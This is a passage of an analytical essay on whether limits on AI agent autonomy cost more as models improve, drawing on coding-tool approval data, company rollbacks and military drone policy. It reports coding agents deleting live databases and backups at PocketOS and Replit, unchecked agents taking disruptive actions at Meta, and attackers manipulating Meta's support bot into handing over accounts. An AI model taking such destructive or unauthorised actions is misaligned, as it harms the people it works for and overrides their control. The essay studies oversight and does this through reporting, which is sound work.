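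They also simulate a future in which machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have. Growth then rises toward 10% a year by 2040, and income approaches infinity before 2060 unless some tasks always need a person. In newer slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) puts growth in this case at 13% by 2040.

Other forecasters expect the last human tasks to disappear sooner. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to Jones, the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than the simulations allow. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that standard growth models generally predict explosive growth once AI can replace labour in most or all tasks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.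 These writers mostly accept that weak links slow growth while they last, but disagree with Jones and Tonetti about how long they will last.

The history of automation gives a rough measure of how much an economy loses by keeping machines out of new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950 but had kept improving the machines they used for tasks already automated. At least 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have been lost, or about one percentage point a year. By 2023, the economy would have been about half as productive as it actually was. The loss thus grew as machines improved, which supports premise 2 over a long enough period.

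The estimate is fragile. It relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks businesses had automated in each year, and the lost share falls to 57% with a σ of 0.1. The hypothetical freeze is also harsher than an advice-only rule, which would still let AI do much of the thinking in the tasks it may not carry out.

Weak links affect premise 3 as well. In Jones's view, they delay the benefits of AI but may make the harms arrive sooner, because damage to a single link can do great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman at programming to hack the financial system long before AI has automated most of the economy. For some years, then, restricting AI agents might prevent a lot of harm while sacrificing few benefits. But an AI that only gives advice could also help a hacker, so limits on autonomy would address only part of this danger.

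### From code to finished software

Software development, where agents are already common, shows the effect of weak links. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, before most developers had such tools. The table gives their estimates of the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone until they finish a task.

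| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 180% rise in commits thus became a 30% rise in releases, the versions that developers package for users. Demirer and colleagues use this pattern to estimate a σ of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, slightly below the value that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. With a σ that low, the weak-link formula implies that if writing code were half the cost of a release, unlimited code would raise releases by only 26%.

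Each of the three generations of tools was more autonomous than the last. Autocomplete, which only makes suggestions, raised commits by 40%. The total increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work alone. The last step, from 2.4 to 2.8 times the original level, is a gain of 17%. Later tools also used better models, so this figure combines the effects of capability and autonomy, as RAND's does.

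How far restricting agents accounts for the missing releases depends on where the bottleneck is. If code piles up because people have to review it, letting agents approve and release their own work would bring growth in releases much closer to growth in code. If the bottleneck is deciding what is worth building, or finding anyone who wants it, removing the review would mainly produce more software that nobody uses.

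Evidence from app stores points at least partly to a shortage of users. Demirer and colleagues tracked four large marketplaces and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, with sharp rises in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four, and a growing share failed to find even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them. The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, where finding users is less of a problem and review may be the main obstacle.

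### How many agents the hardware can run

In RAND's simulations, the number of agents per unit of computing capital (χ) explains more of Agent World's lead than any other parameter. The share of output invested in computing and the productivity of agents in research also matter a lot. Some of χ's importance comes from the thousandfold range Sytsma gave it, since a parameter that varies more usually explains more of the results.

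Recent data suggest that the computing needed to run an AI agent is falling much faster than Sytsma allowed for. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6, so the number of agents per unit of computing rose by about 77%. In Sytsma's formulas, χ can rise by at most about 18% a year, even with the strongest feedback from cheaper computing. At 77% a year, χ would go from the bottom of Sytsma's range to the top in about 12 years.

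The projection rests on only one year of data, and Epoch AI's figure is easier to increase than χ. The figure measures how much agent activity the hardware can support, whereas χ counts agents that can each do a person's whole job. If agents could do every job, growth at this pace would push the economy towards RAND's most extreme runs. But if they could do only a third of the economy's work, as in the earlier example, even unlimited capacity would add no more than 50% to output with σ at 0.5.

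## How much autonomy companies and users have granted

Cheaper computing lets companies run more agents, but people still decide how much each agent may do unsupervised. If restrictions sacrifice more value as agents become more capable, we would expect people to have loosened them as models improved, at least where nothing prevented it. Coding tools provide the best evidence of whether they have, because their makers can count how often users approve an agent's actions, interrupt it or let it run.

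### What Claude Code's users allowed

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and the company's public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It sees only single tool calls through the API, such as one search or one file edit, but these come from thousands of customers. A "turn" in the table lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

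| Measure | From | To | What differs between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% | User's experience (under 50 sessions, about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% | User's experience |
| Length of the longest 0.1% of turns | Under 25 minutes | Over 45 minutes | Date (late September 2025, early January 2026) |
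| Human interventions per session inside Anthropic | 5.4 | 3.3 | Date (August 2025, December 2025) |
| API tool calls with some human involvement | 87% | 67% | Complexity of the task (minimal, high) |

Apart from the interruptions, every row suggests more autonomy. But only two rows compare figures from different dates, and users gained experience over those months while the models improved. No row compares a weaker model with a stronger one.

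Run length grew only in a few ambitious uses. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, and nearly every percentile below the 99th barely changed. Anthropic points out that new users, who tend to be cautious, kept arriving and may have hidden a change in existing users' habits. After mid-January the longest turns shortened somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic suspects that people also returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

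Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled while interventions fell by about 40%. This is consistent with better models needing less help, but staff also had four more months to learn the tool, and a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded.

The API figures fit the argument that restricting agents becomes costlier as they grow more capable quite well. The share of tool calls that involved no person was 13% on simple tasks, such as editing one line of code, and 33% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's first explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, which is an instance of Amdahl's law. It also suspects that experienced users, who grant more freedom anyway, bring more of the complex tasks. The true shares are probably higher, because the model that classified the calls sometimes wrongly labeled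 them as involving a person.

The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret. Anthropic takes it as a sign that experienced users stop approving each action and monitor the work instead, which would mean that they keep control with less effort. Yet only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step personally. Part of the rise also comes from giving up approvals, since a user who approves every action can refuse the next request and seldom needs to interrupt.

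Users have kept more control over what an agent does than over how it does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users also reject Claude's plans far more often than its permission requests.

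### From manual to automated approval

During 2026 Anthropic changed what Claude Code does when a user expresses no preference.

| Date | Setting |
|---|---|
| Until March 2026 | The user approves each file write and shell command |
| March 2026 | Automated approval becomes available as an option, at first on Team plans |
| 14 August 2026 | Automated approval becomes the default for new sessions on individual paid plans and Team plans |
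| Late October 2026 | The same default begins to reach most other Claude apps on those plans |
| December 2026 | Recent versions of Claude Code start in automated approval on every plan, unless a setting changes this |

Anthropic introduced the option with some caution. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, an administrator had to approve its use, and Anthropic left it off by default in the desktop app. Large companies on Enterprise plans still had to opt in after the August change, to give their administrators time to review it. Anthropic's current documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work and unfamiliar code.

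By August many users had already found other ways to avoid manual approval. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic considers many of these rules equivalent in practice to permitting any command. The new default therefore loosened the restriction for people who had been approving actions one by one, but added a check for anyone who switched to it from bypass mode.

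The approval setting has a large effect by itself. Anthropic reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions with automated approval than under the old default. By comparison, the longest turns in the February study almost doubled over three months, during which the model changed several times. People probably choose automated approval for their longer jobs, so the setting doesn't explain all of the ninefold difference.

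Users of Amazon's coding tool, Kiro, approve almost exactly the same share of permission requests as users of Claude Code. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) analyses one week of interactive sessions in Kiro's command-line version. In these sessions, 15.8% of tool calls triggered a permission request, and users approved 97.1% of the requests, so they stopped roughly one tool call in 220. In 13.4% of sessions, users had turned on a setting that trusts all tools, so they received no permission requests.

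Amazon responded in November with its own automated approval feature, but left it off by default. In an earlier two-week trial by Amazon staff, existing rules settled about 70% of actions, and the automated review handled the rest, passing only about 2% of those to a person. People therefore had to review about 0.6% of all actions, whereas 15.8% of tool calls had prompted an approval request before. The two samples cover different people, but the drop is far too large for that to be the main reason.

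After seeing their users remove the same restriction, two competing companies each offered a safer way to remove it. This supports the argument's first premise, that autonomy is worth something to the people who can grant it. It is weaker evidence that the value of autonomy grows with capability, because clicking "approve" dozens of times a day would annoy people even if models had stopped improving.

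Some users who rely on automated approval also make exceptions for actions that reach other people or are hard to undo. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses automated approval for all coding work but reviews Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. An engineer at Gusto, a business software company, goes back to checking each call when an agent works on live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, requires approval before agents message other people.

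### The gap between permitted and possible autonomy

Anthropic concluded in February that models could handle more autonomy than users gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take humans nearly five hours with a 50% success rate. In Claude Code, the typical turn lasted less than a minute, and the longest 0.1% lasted about 42 minutes or more.

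Anthropic warns that the two measures are not directly comparable, because the horizon is measured in a person's working time and a turn in elapsed time. The gap at the top may therefore not be real. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 42 minutes. The horizon also assumes only a 50% chance of success, which is too low for many users to leave an agent unsupervised, so they may be right to delegate much less than the horizon suggests.

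Comparing people who use the same models gives better evidence of a gap. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, and the chatbot ChatGPT. Most of the authors work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors. The table gives the paper's figures for the four weeks up to June 2026. Tokens are the small units of text a model produces.

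| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of the output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| People with individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| People with organisational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Johnston and colleagues argue that capability alone doesn't determine how much people delegate, because use varies even where the same model is available. They attribute the differences to access to the relevant files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and whether anyone has set up a way to review the results. OpenAI's staff also have no usage limits, and many work closely with these systems. The table shows who uses an agent at all, which is only a loose measure of how much freedom the agent gets.

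People are asking AI agents to do longer tasks. Between January and June 2026, the share of individual Codex users who had requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold. In May, according to OpenAI, more than 70% of users requested something that would take a person over an hour. These are estimates of what people requested, and some of the requests will have failed.

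How much autonomy people grant agents also seems to depend heavily on individual temperament. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers to rate, from one to five, how independently they let agents work in each of 11 activities. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Even in testing, which developers delegated most freely, 12% supervised agents closely, and 13% let agents work independently in planning, which they delegated least.

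If restrictions had become such a disadvantage that everyone had to loosen them, developers' habits should vary less than they do in the survey. A programmer who watches every step can evidently still work alongside one who doesn't. But the survey covers only a few weeks in August and September 2026, so it can't show whether cautious developers are moving toward granting as much autonomy as the others.

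Developers' accounts suggest they want to keep some control. In the survey, 57% watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, and 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, more than half of the answers were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or a way to undo results. Better tools might meet these requests, which better models alone would not.

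Even when people formally supervise agents, their supervision may do little. In the same survey, 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely, and those who granted more autonomy tended to do so more often. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. These results, along with the 1,053 testers who let most dangerous commands through, are a reason not to treat a high rate of human involvement as a measure of human control.

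### Finance, customer service and medicine

Software is an unusually easy field in which to give agents autonomy, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API data came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Across all fields, 73% of calls appeared to have a person in the loop in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Only 0.8% of actions looked irreversible.

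That 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 actions in a sample of just under a million. The share may also be low more because coding agents mostly read and edit files than because anyone is being cautious. Anthropic often can't see what happens after a call, so some agents that appear to act alone may have their work reviewed later, and some of the riskiest actions were probably tests.

Companies that build agents for their own operations also rely on people. *Measuring Agents in Production*, a December 2025 survey with case studies, found that 74% of respondents had people check the agents' output. In one case, an agent recommends how to keep a company's systems running and engineers carry out the recommendation, so the agent is effectively a tool AI.

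In ordinary chatbot use, the autonomy users grant has hardly changed. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) divides conversations into automation, where the user hands over a task, and augmentation, where user and model work on it together. According to PPC Land, augmentation rose from 52% to 53% of Claude.ai conversations between November 2025 and February 2026. People who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to hand over whole tasks than newer users, the opposite of the pattern in Claude Code. They may have learned that collaboration works better, or they may have differed from newer users from the start. The comparison also leaves out people who tried Claude and gave up.

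In the same report, automation fell sharply across the API data as a whole, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. But automated trading and market operations at least doubled their share of API use in three months, as did automated sales outreach. The trading category includes agents that only watch markets or propose investments, so it doesn't measure how many agents can spend money.

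Liability keeps some users from giving agents more autonomy. Fortune (2026) reports on researchers who see a "guarantee gap" in finance: safety techniques make an agent's mistakes less likely, but users want an enforceable promise before they delegate anything important. The financial system cannot hold an agent liable, so a person is responsible for the loss, and that person rationally delegates little. A more capable model would narrow this gap only to the extent that it made losses rarer. Insurance or a cap on losses could narrow it without a better model.

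There is much less evidence about medicine. Anthropic rated clusters of API activity for autonomy on a scale of one to ten, and agents that retrieve patients' records scored 3.2, while agents that trade cryptocurrency scored 7.7. Garner Health has made automated approval the default for all 550 employees, but they use it for software and office work, not treatment.

### Companies that took autonomy back

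Some companies have restored a restriction after an accident. In March 2026, Amazon's shopping site went down for nearly six hours. An internal briefing note mentioned a trend of incidents involving AI-assisted changes, according to Futurism's *Amazon Admits Extensive AI Use Is Wreaking Havoc on Its Core Business*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon then required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change.

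Not all of the accidents count against autonomy. At Amazon's cloud division, engineers had let an AI coding tool make changes on its own, and in one case it deleted and recreated an entire coding environment. Amazon blamed the access that users had given the tool. But Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that, according to Amazon, only one of the shopping site's failures directly involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The AI only advised and a person acted, as advocates of tool AI recommend.

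Meta went further towards giving agents autonomy before it drew back. According to *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, The Next Web's summary of a Reuters investigation, the company considered having agents do much of its employees' daily work, supervised by small teams. Changes to its internal code rose 220% in a year, but those that reached users as new or improved features rose only 36%, a gap similar to the one between commits and releases on GitHub. An employee complained in an internal post in April that unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions". Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose 70%.

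In May Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cancelled a second round of cuts planned for November, hours before the first round eliminated about 8,000 jobs. Reuters could not establish why. The losses came before his decision, but low morale or disappointing output could also explain it, and Meta did not announce tighter limits on what agents may do. In June attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support bot. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, anyone could do this by asking the bot to replace the email address on the account.

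Other restrictions came back in a form that is less of a burden than approving every step. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and all the backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Mondaq's *The AI Didn’t Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There* notes that nobody had configured the agent to ask before running destructive commands, and that the hosting provider, Railway, deleted the data without asking for confirmation. Railway has since added a delay before deletions. Such a delay hardly slows an agent's ordinary work, however capable the agent becomes.

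Being able to undo an agent's mistakes weakens the case for restricting it, and can make a restriction unnecessary, because the restriction then prevents less harm. This applies mainly to digital work, where agents are already common. When an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database in July 2025, Replit restored it from saved checkpoints. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* (2026) describes products that roll back an agent's changes to files and databases, but one of their makers warns that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's own systems are harder to reverse.

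Companies seem to withdraw customer service agents often. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers by Sinch, a communications company. About 74% said their company had withdrawn or shut down an agent that dealt with customers, most often because it exposed customer data. The figure was 81% among companies with the most developed rules for AI, perhaps because they notice more problems or are readier to act on them. Sinch sells to this market, and the 74% includes companies that withdrew one agent but kept others running.

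ITPro reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia and Klarna, a payments company, both partly reversed their moves to automated customer support. Klarna had claimed that its AI did the work of about 700 customer service agents. It later planned to hire more people, keeping AI for basic support and offering human staff as a premium service. If customers will pay to deal with a person, restricting AI can bring in money as well as cost money, and a company that does so won't necessarily fall behind its rivals.

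### Separating capability from habit

We can't yet tell from these records how much of the loosening is due to better models. Anthropic argues that capability is not the whole cause, mainly because the longest turns grew smoothly, without a jump at each new release. That is suggestive, but users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which softens any jump. The effects of habit and capability are also hard to separate, since people learn to trust an agent partly because it keeps succeeding.

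There is an arithmetical problem as well. For any user, today's date equals the date of signing up plus the time since then. As months pass, experience and the quality of the latest model rise together, so following users over time cannot tell the two apart. It takes people with equal experience who use different models. With invented shares of sessions on full auto-approval, the result might look like this:

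| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Users with 50 sessions | 20% | 24% |
| Users with 750 sessions | 38% | 44% |

In this table, experience adds 18 to 20 percentage points, and the better model adds only 4 to 6. If the figures in the right-hand column were 40% and 60%, capability would matter about as much as experience. Companies could fill in such a table today, because older models remain available for a while after each release. But people who choose the newest model may already be bolder, so the comparison would be much more convincing if the company assigned models at random.

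Anthropic has partly separated the effect of users' expertise from other differences between sessions. Experts' prompts set off about 12 actions each and novices' about five, a ratio of 2.4. After Anthropic adjusted for the month, the model family, the kind of work, its value and the user's occupation, each of the four steps from novice to expert added only 9% more actions, which compounds to a ratio of about 1.4. Most of the apparent effect of expertise thus came from those other differences. The same regression must contain an estimate for each model family, and publishing those estimates would give a first idea of how many more actions a prompt sets off with a better model.

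Outside researchers also have some data. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) assembled 20,574 sessions from 1,639 public code repositories. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026 and include users' prompts and agents' actions. Researchers could follow the same repository through several releases and see whether its developers step in less often after each one. However, developers who publish their sessions are not typical, and researchers would need logs that recorded which permissions each agent had.

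Researchers can use the change of default on 14 August to measure the effect of product design. From that date, new sessions on individual and Team plans started with automated approval, while Enterprise customers, who had access to the same models, had to opt in for some time afterwards. If run lengths jumped only on the individual and Team plans, the setting caused the jump.

None of this would test premise 2 directly, because how much autonomy people grant is not the same as what it is worth to them. To test the premise, a company would have to randomly assign both the model and the approval setting, then compare how much usable work each combination produces. If automated approval raised output by 10% with the older model and 40% with the newer one, restricting the newer model would lose proportionally more work. If it raised output by 25% with both, users would be escaping an annoyance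 that had not grown worse. Recording the damage in each group would show whether the net loss from restriction had risen as well.

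## Restrictions on autonomy in war

In the war in Ukraine, people still choose most of the targets, even though both sides build millions of drones a year and let software do some of the pilot's work. The war is the best test of whether limits on autonomy are dropped sooner in war than anywhere else. We might expect them to be, because the enemy benefits from every delay. Armed forces can't run a randomised trial to learn how useful autonomy is, as a software company could, so they find out in combat.

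Four pressures push armies towards autonomy. Premise 2 concerns costs that grow with capability, so it matters how far each pressure depends on AI.

| Pressure | Would it exist with mediocre AI? | What more capable AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming cuts the link to the pilot | Yes | A drone without a link can do more by itself |
| Attacks arrive faster than people react | Yes | Little so far in air defence, a lot in computer networks |
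| Operators are scarce and get killed | Yes | One person can direct more drones |
| Targets outnumber reviewers | Hardly | Software finds more targets |

### Jamming

Pilots steer most drones in Ukraine by watching video from an onboard camera. Jamming can cut the link between pilot and drone and block GPS. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes a common remedy called terminal guidance. The pilot picks a target, and if the link fails, the drone continues towards it alone. Steckler cites a 2025 report by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raises the share of drones that reach their target from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes remain imprecise.

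One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300, and the cheapest attack drones cost $400, according to an opinion piece on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army spends about $2,700 for each drone that reaches its target without guidance, and about $930 with it. An army can make this saving while the pilot still chooses the target.

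If a rule requires people to choose targets, a drone can't attack when its link to the pilot fails before the pilot has found one. If this happens on 60 of every 100 flights, and pilots hit a target on half of the other 40, only 20 flights succeed.

| Accuracy of a drone choosing its own target | Hits with the rule | Hits without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | 26 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 20 | 50 | 2.5 |
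| 100% | 20 | 80 | 4 |

In this example the gap and the ratio both grow with capability, as premise 2 requires, but the amount of jamming limits them. If only 20 flights lose their link, even a perfect drone raises hits only from 40 to 60, a ratio of 1.5.

Armies can also respond to jamming by protecting the link instead of making their drones more autonomous. A growing number of Ukrainian drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming doesn't affect. In the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, a fibre-optic model from the Ukrainian firm SkyFall scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up. The judges considered factors such as ease of use and speed of production, so the score doesn't measure resistance to jamming alone.

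### Speed

Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each shot. The Cipher Brief's piece on Ukraine argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised system fire under rules set in advance.

Suppose 30 drones arrive within five minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to approve each shot. The operator can approve only 15 shots, so at least half of the drones get through, even if they are simple ones. Requiring approval is already a serious handicap, and better AI worsens it only by making attacks larger or faster. Swarms of cooperating drones might do that, but they remain immature, and the head of one Ukrainian drone company called the state of swarming "overstated" in January 2026.

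As AI grows more capable, defenders of computer networks have less time to act. A second opinion piece in The Cipher Brief cites an industry tracker showing that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first attack that uses it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Taking a day to approve a repair did little harm in 2021, but now the attack may come before the repair is approved.

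### Scarce operators

Russia's Rubicon drone unit strikes Ukrainian forces well behind the front. According to The Cipher Brief, one Ukrainian brigade reported losing up to 70% of its drone operators in a week, and front-line units have only 50% to 60% of the soldiers they should have. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants to take operators off the battlefield, first by letting them fly drones from anywhere in the country and eventually by making the drones fully autonomous.

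Remote control protects operators while still letting people choose the targets. In late 2025, armed ground robots held Ukrainian front-line positions for 45 days while people controlled them from safe locations. But remote control doesn't ease a shortage of pilots if each pilot still flies one drone at a time. An army would need drones capable enough for one person to direct several at once, so in this case the value of autonomy does grow with capability.

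Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025 and kept recruiting because, according to Steckler, people still outperformed the available autonomous systems. Soldiers told Steckler that a pilot needs about three months to become minimally effective.

### More targets than reviewers

Ukraine's Avengers system analyses video from drones and cameras and can flag up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief. People check the targets and decide which deserve scarce ammunition, and the system itself doesn't fire. If each check takes ten minutes, 12,000 checks take 2,000 hours, or a working week for 50 people. An army can spare 50 people, but they have to check the targets before they move.

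American figures show how the load grows with better AI. Steckler cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency who said computer vision raised the number of targets American forces could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. Adding Anthropic's model Claude to Maven, the military's targeting software, raised the number to 5,000. If an analyst spent ten minutes on each target, 100 targets a day would occupy about two analysts on eight-hour shifts, and 5,000 would occupy about 104.

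However, a person needs to approve only the targets that the army attacks. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Seven analysts could spend ten minutes on each. So the burden of requiring approval depends on the supply of weapons as well as on AI, and it would be much greater with millions of cheap drones than with a limited stock of missiles.

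Ten minutes may also be too short to find out what a building is used for, which can take much longer than confirming that it is there. During the same war, an airstrike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed more than 175 children and teachers, and the Pentagon opened an investigation. AI may or may not have played a part in the strike.

Commanders under pressure can keep the approval step but shorten it until it provides little control, much as tired programmers approve commands without reading them. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said at a congressional hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person deciding often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation.

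### What American policy requires and permits

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't say which levels are appropriate. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the directive's first version, stresses that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The same is true of the 2023 version.

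Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only the targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A drone sent against a particular formation of tanks is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a certain model is autonomous. Terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous if the operator chose the target.

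Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and senior officials must approve it again before the military fields it. Several kinds of weapon need no such review, including supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against missiles or mass attacks, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. An interceptor like Octopus would probably be exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and the directive doesn't cover cyber operations.

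In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet had to go through the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or projects had stayed within the exemptions. In both cases, the review had burdened the armed forces very little by then.

The review requirement could become more burdensome as software changes faster. The directive requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Ukraine used to take one to two years to test and approve unmanned systems, and now takes as little as two weeks. Repeated senior reviews would be a much heavier burden for an army that rewrites its drones' software at that pace than for one that updates it every few years.

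### The rules in 2026

In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that describes an expected shift from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would then be "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The chapter says adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems", but warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously.

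In June, the White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews to keep up with AI's capabilities. In mid-September, Oliverio still cited the directive's 2023 version as Pentagon policy.

British officials are considering dropping the requirement that people always choose targets, according to a Financial Times report cited in Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One official explained that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". Semafor adds that other NATO countries are debating similar changes, and that drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control.

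The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the American military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command's stated mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems quickly. Despite its name, that mission does not require weapons that choose their own targets, since remotely piloted drones are also unmanned.

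The command doesn't exist yet. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it without Congress, but that some of the budget and purchasing powers the Pentagon wants may need legislation. By December, support in Congress looked weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

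Existing safeguards can also weaken without anyone repealing them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes how the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects about guidelines the Pentagon issued in 2021. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Steckler adds that in 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74%.

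### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026) reports that the government refused to accept any restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*.

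Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which ruled out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it would enforce this by keeping its models in the cloud, because an autonomous weapon needs a model on board. Transformer considers that a weak safeguard, since a model in a data centre can do most of the work that leads up to a strike. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the company doesn't get to make operational decisions.

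Courts have split over the designations. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

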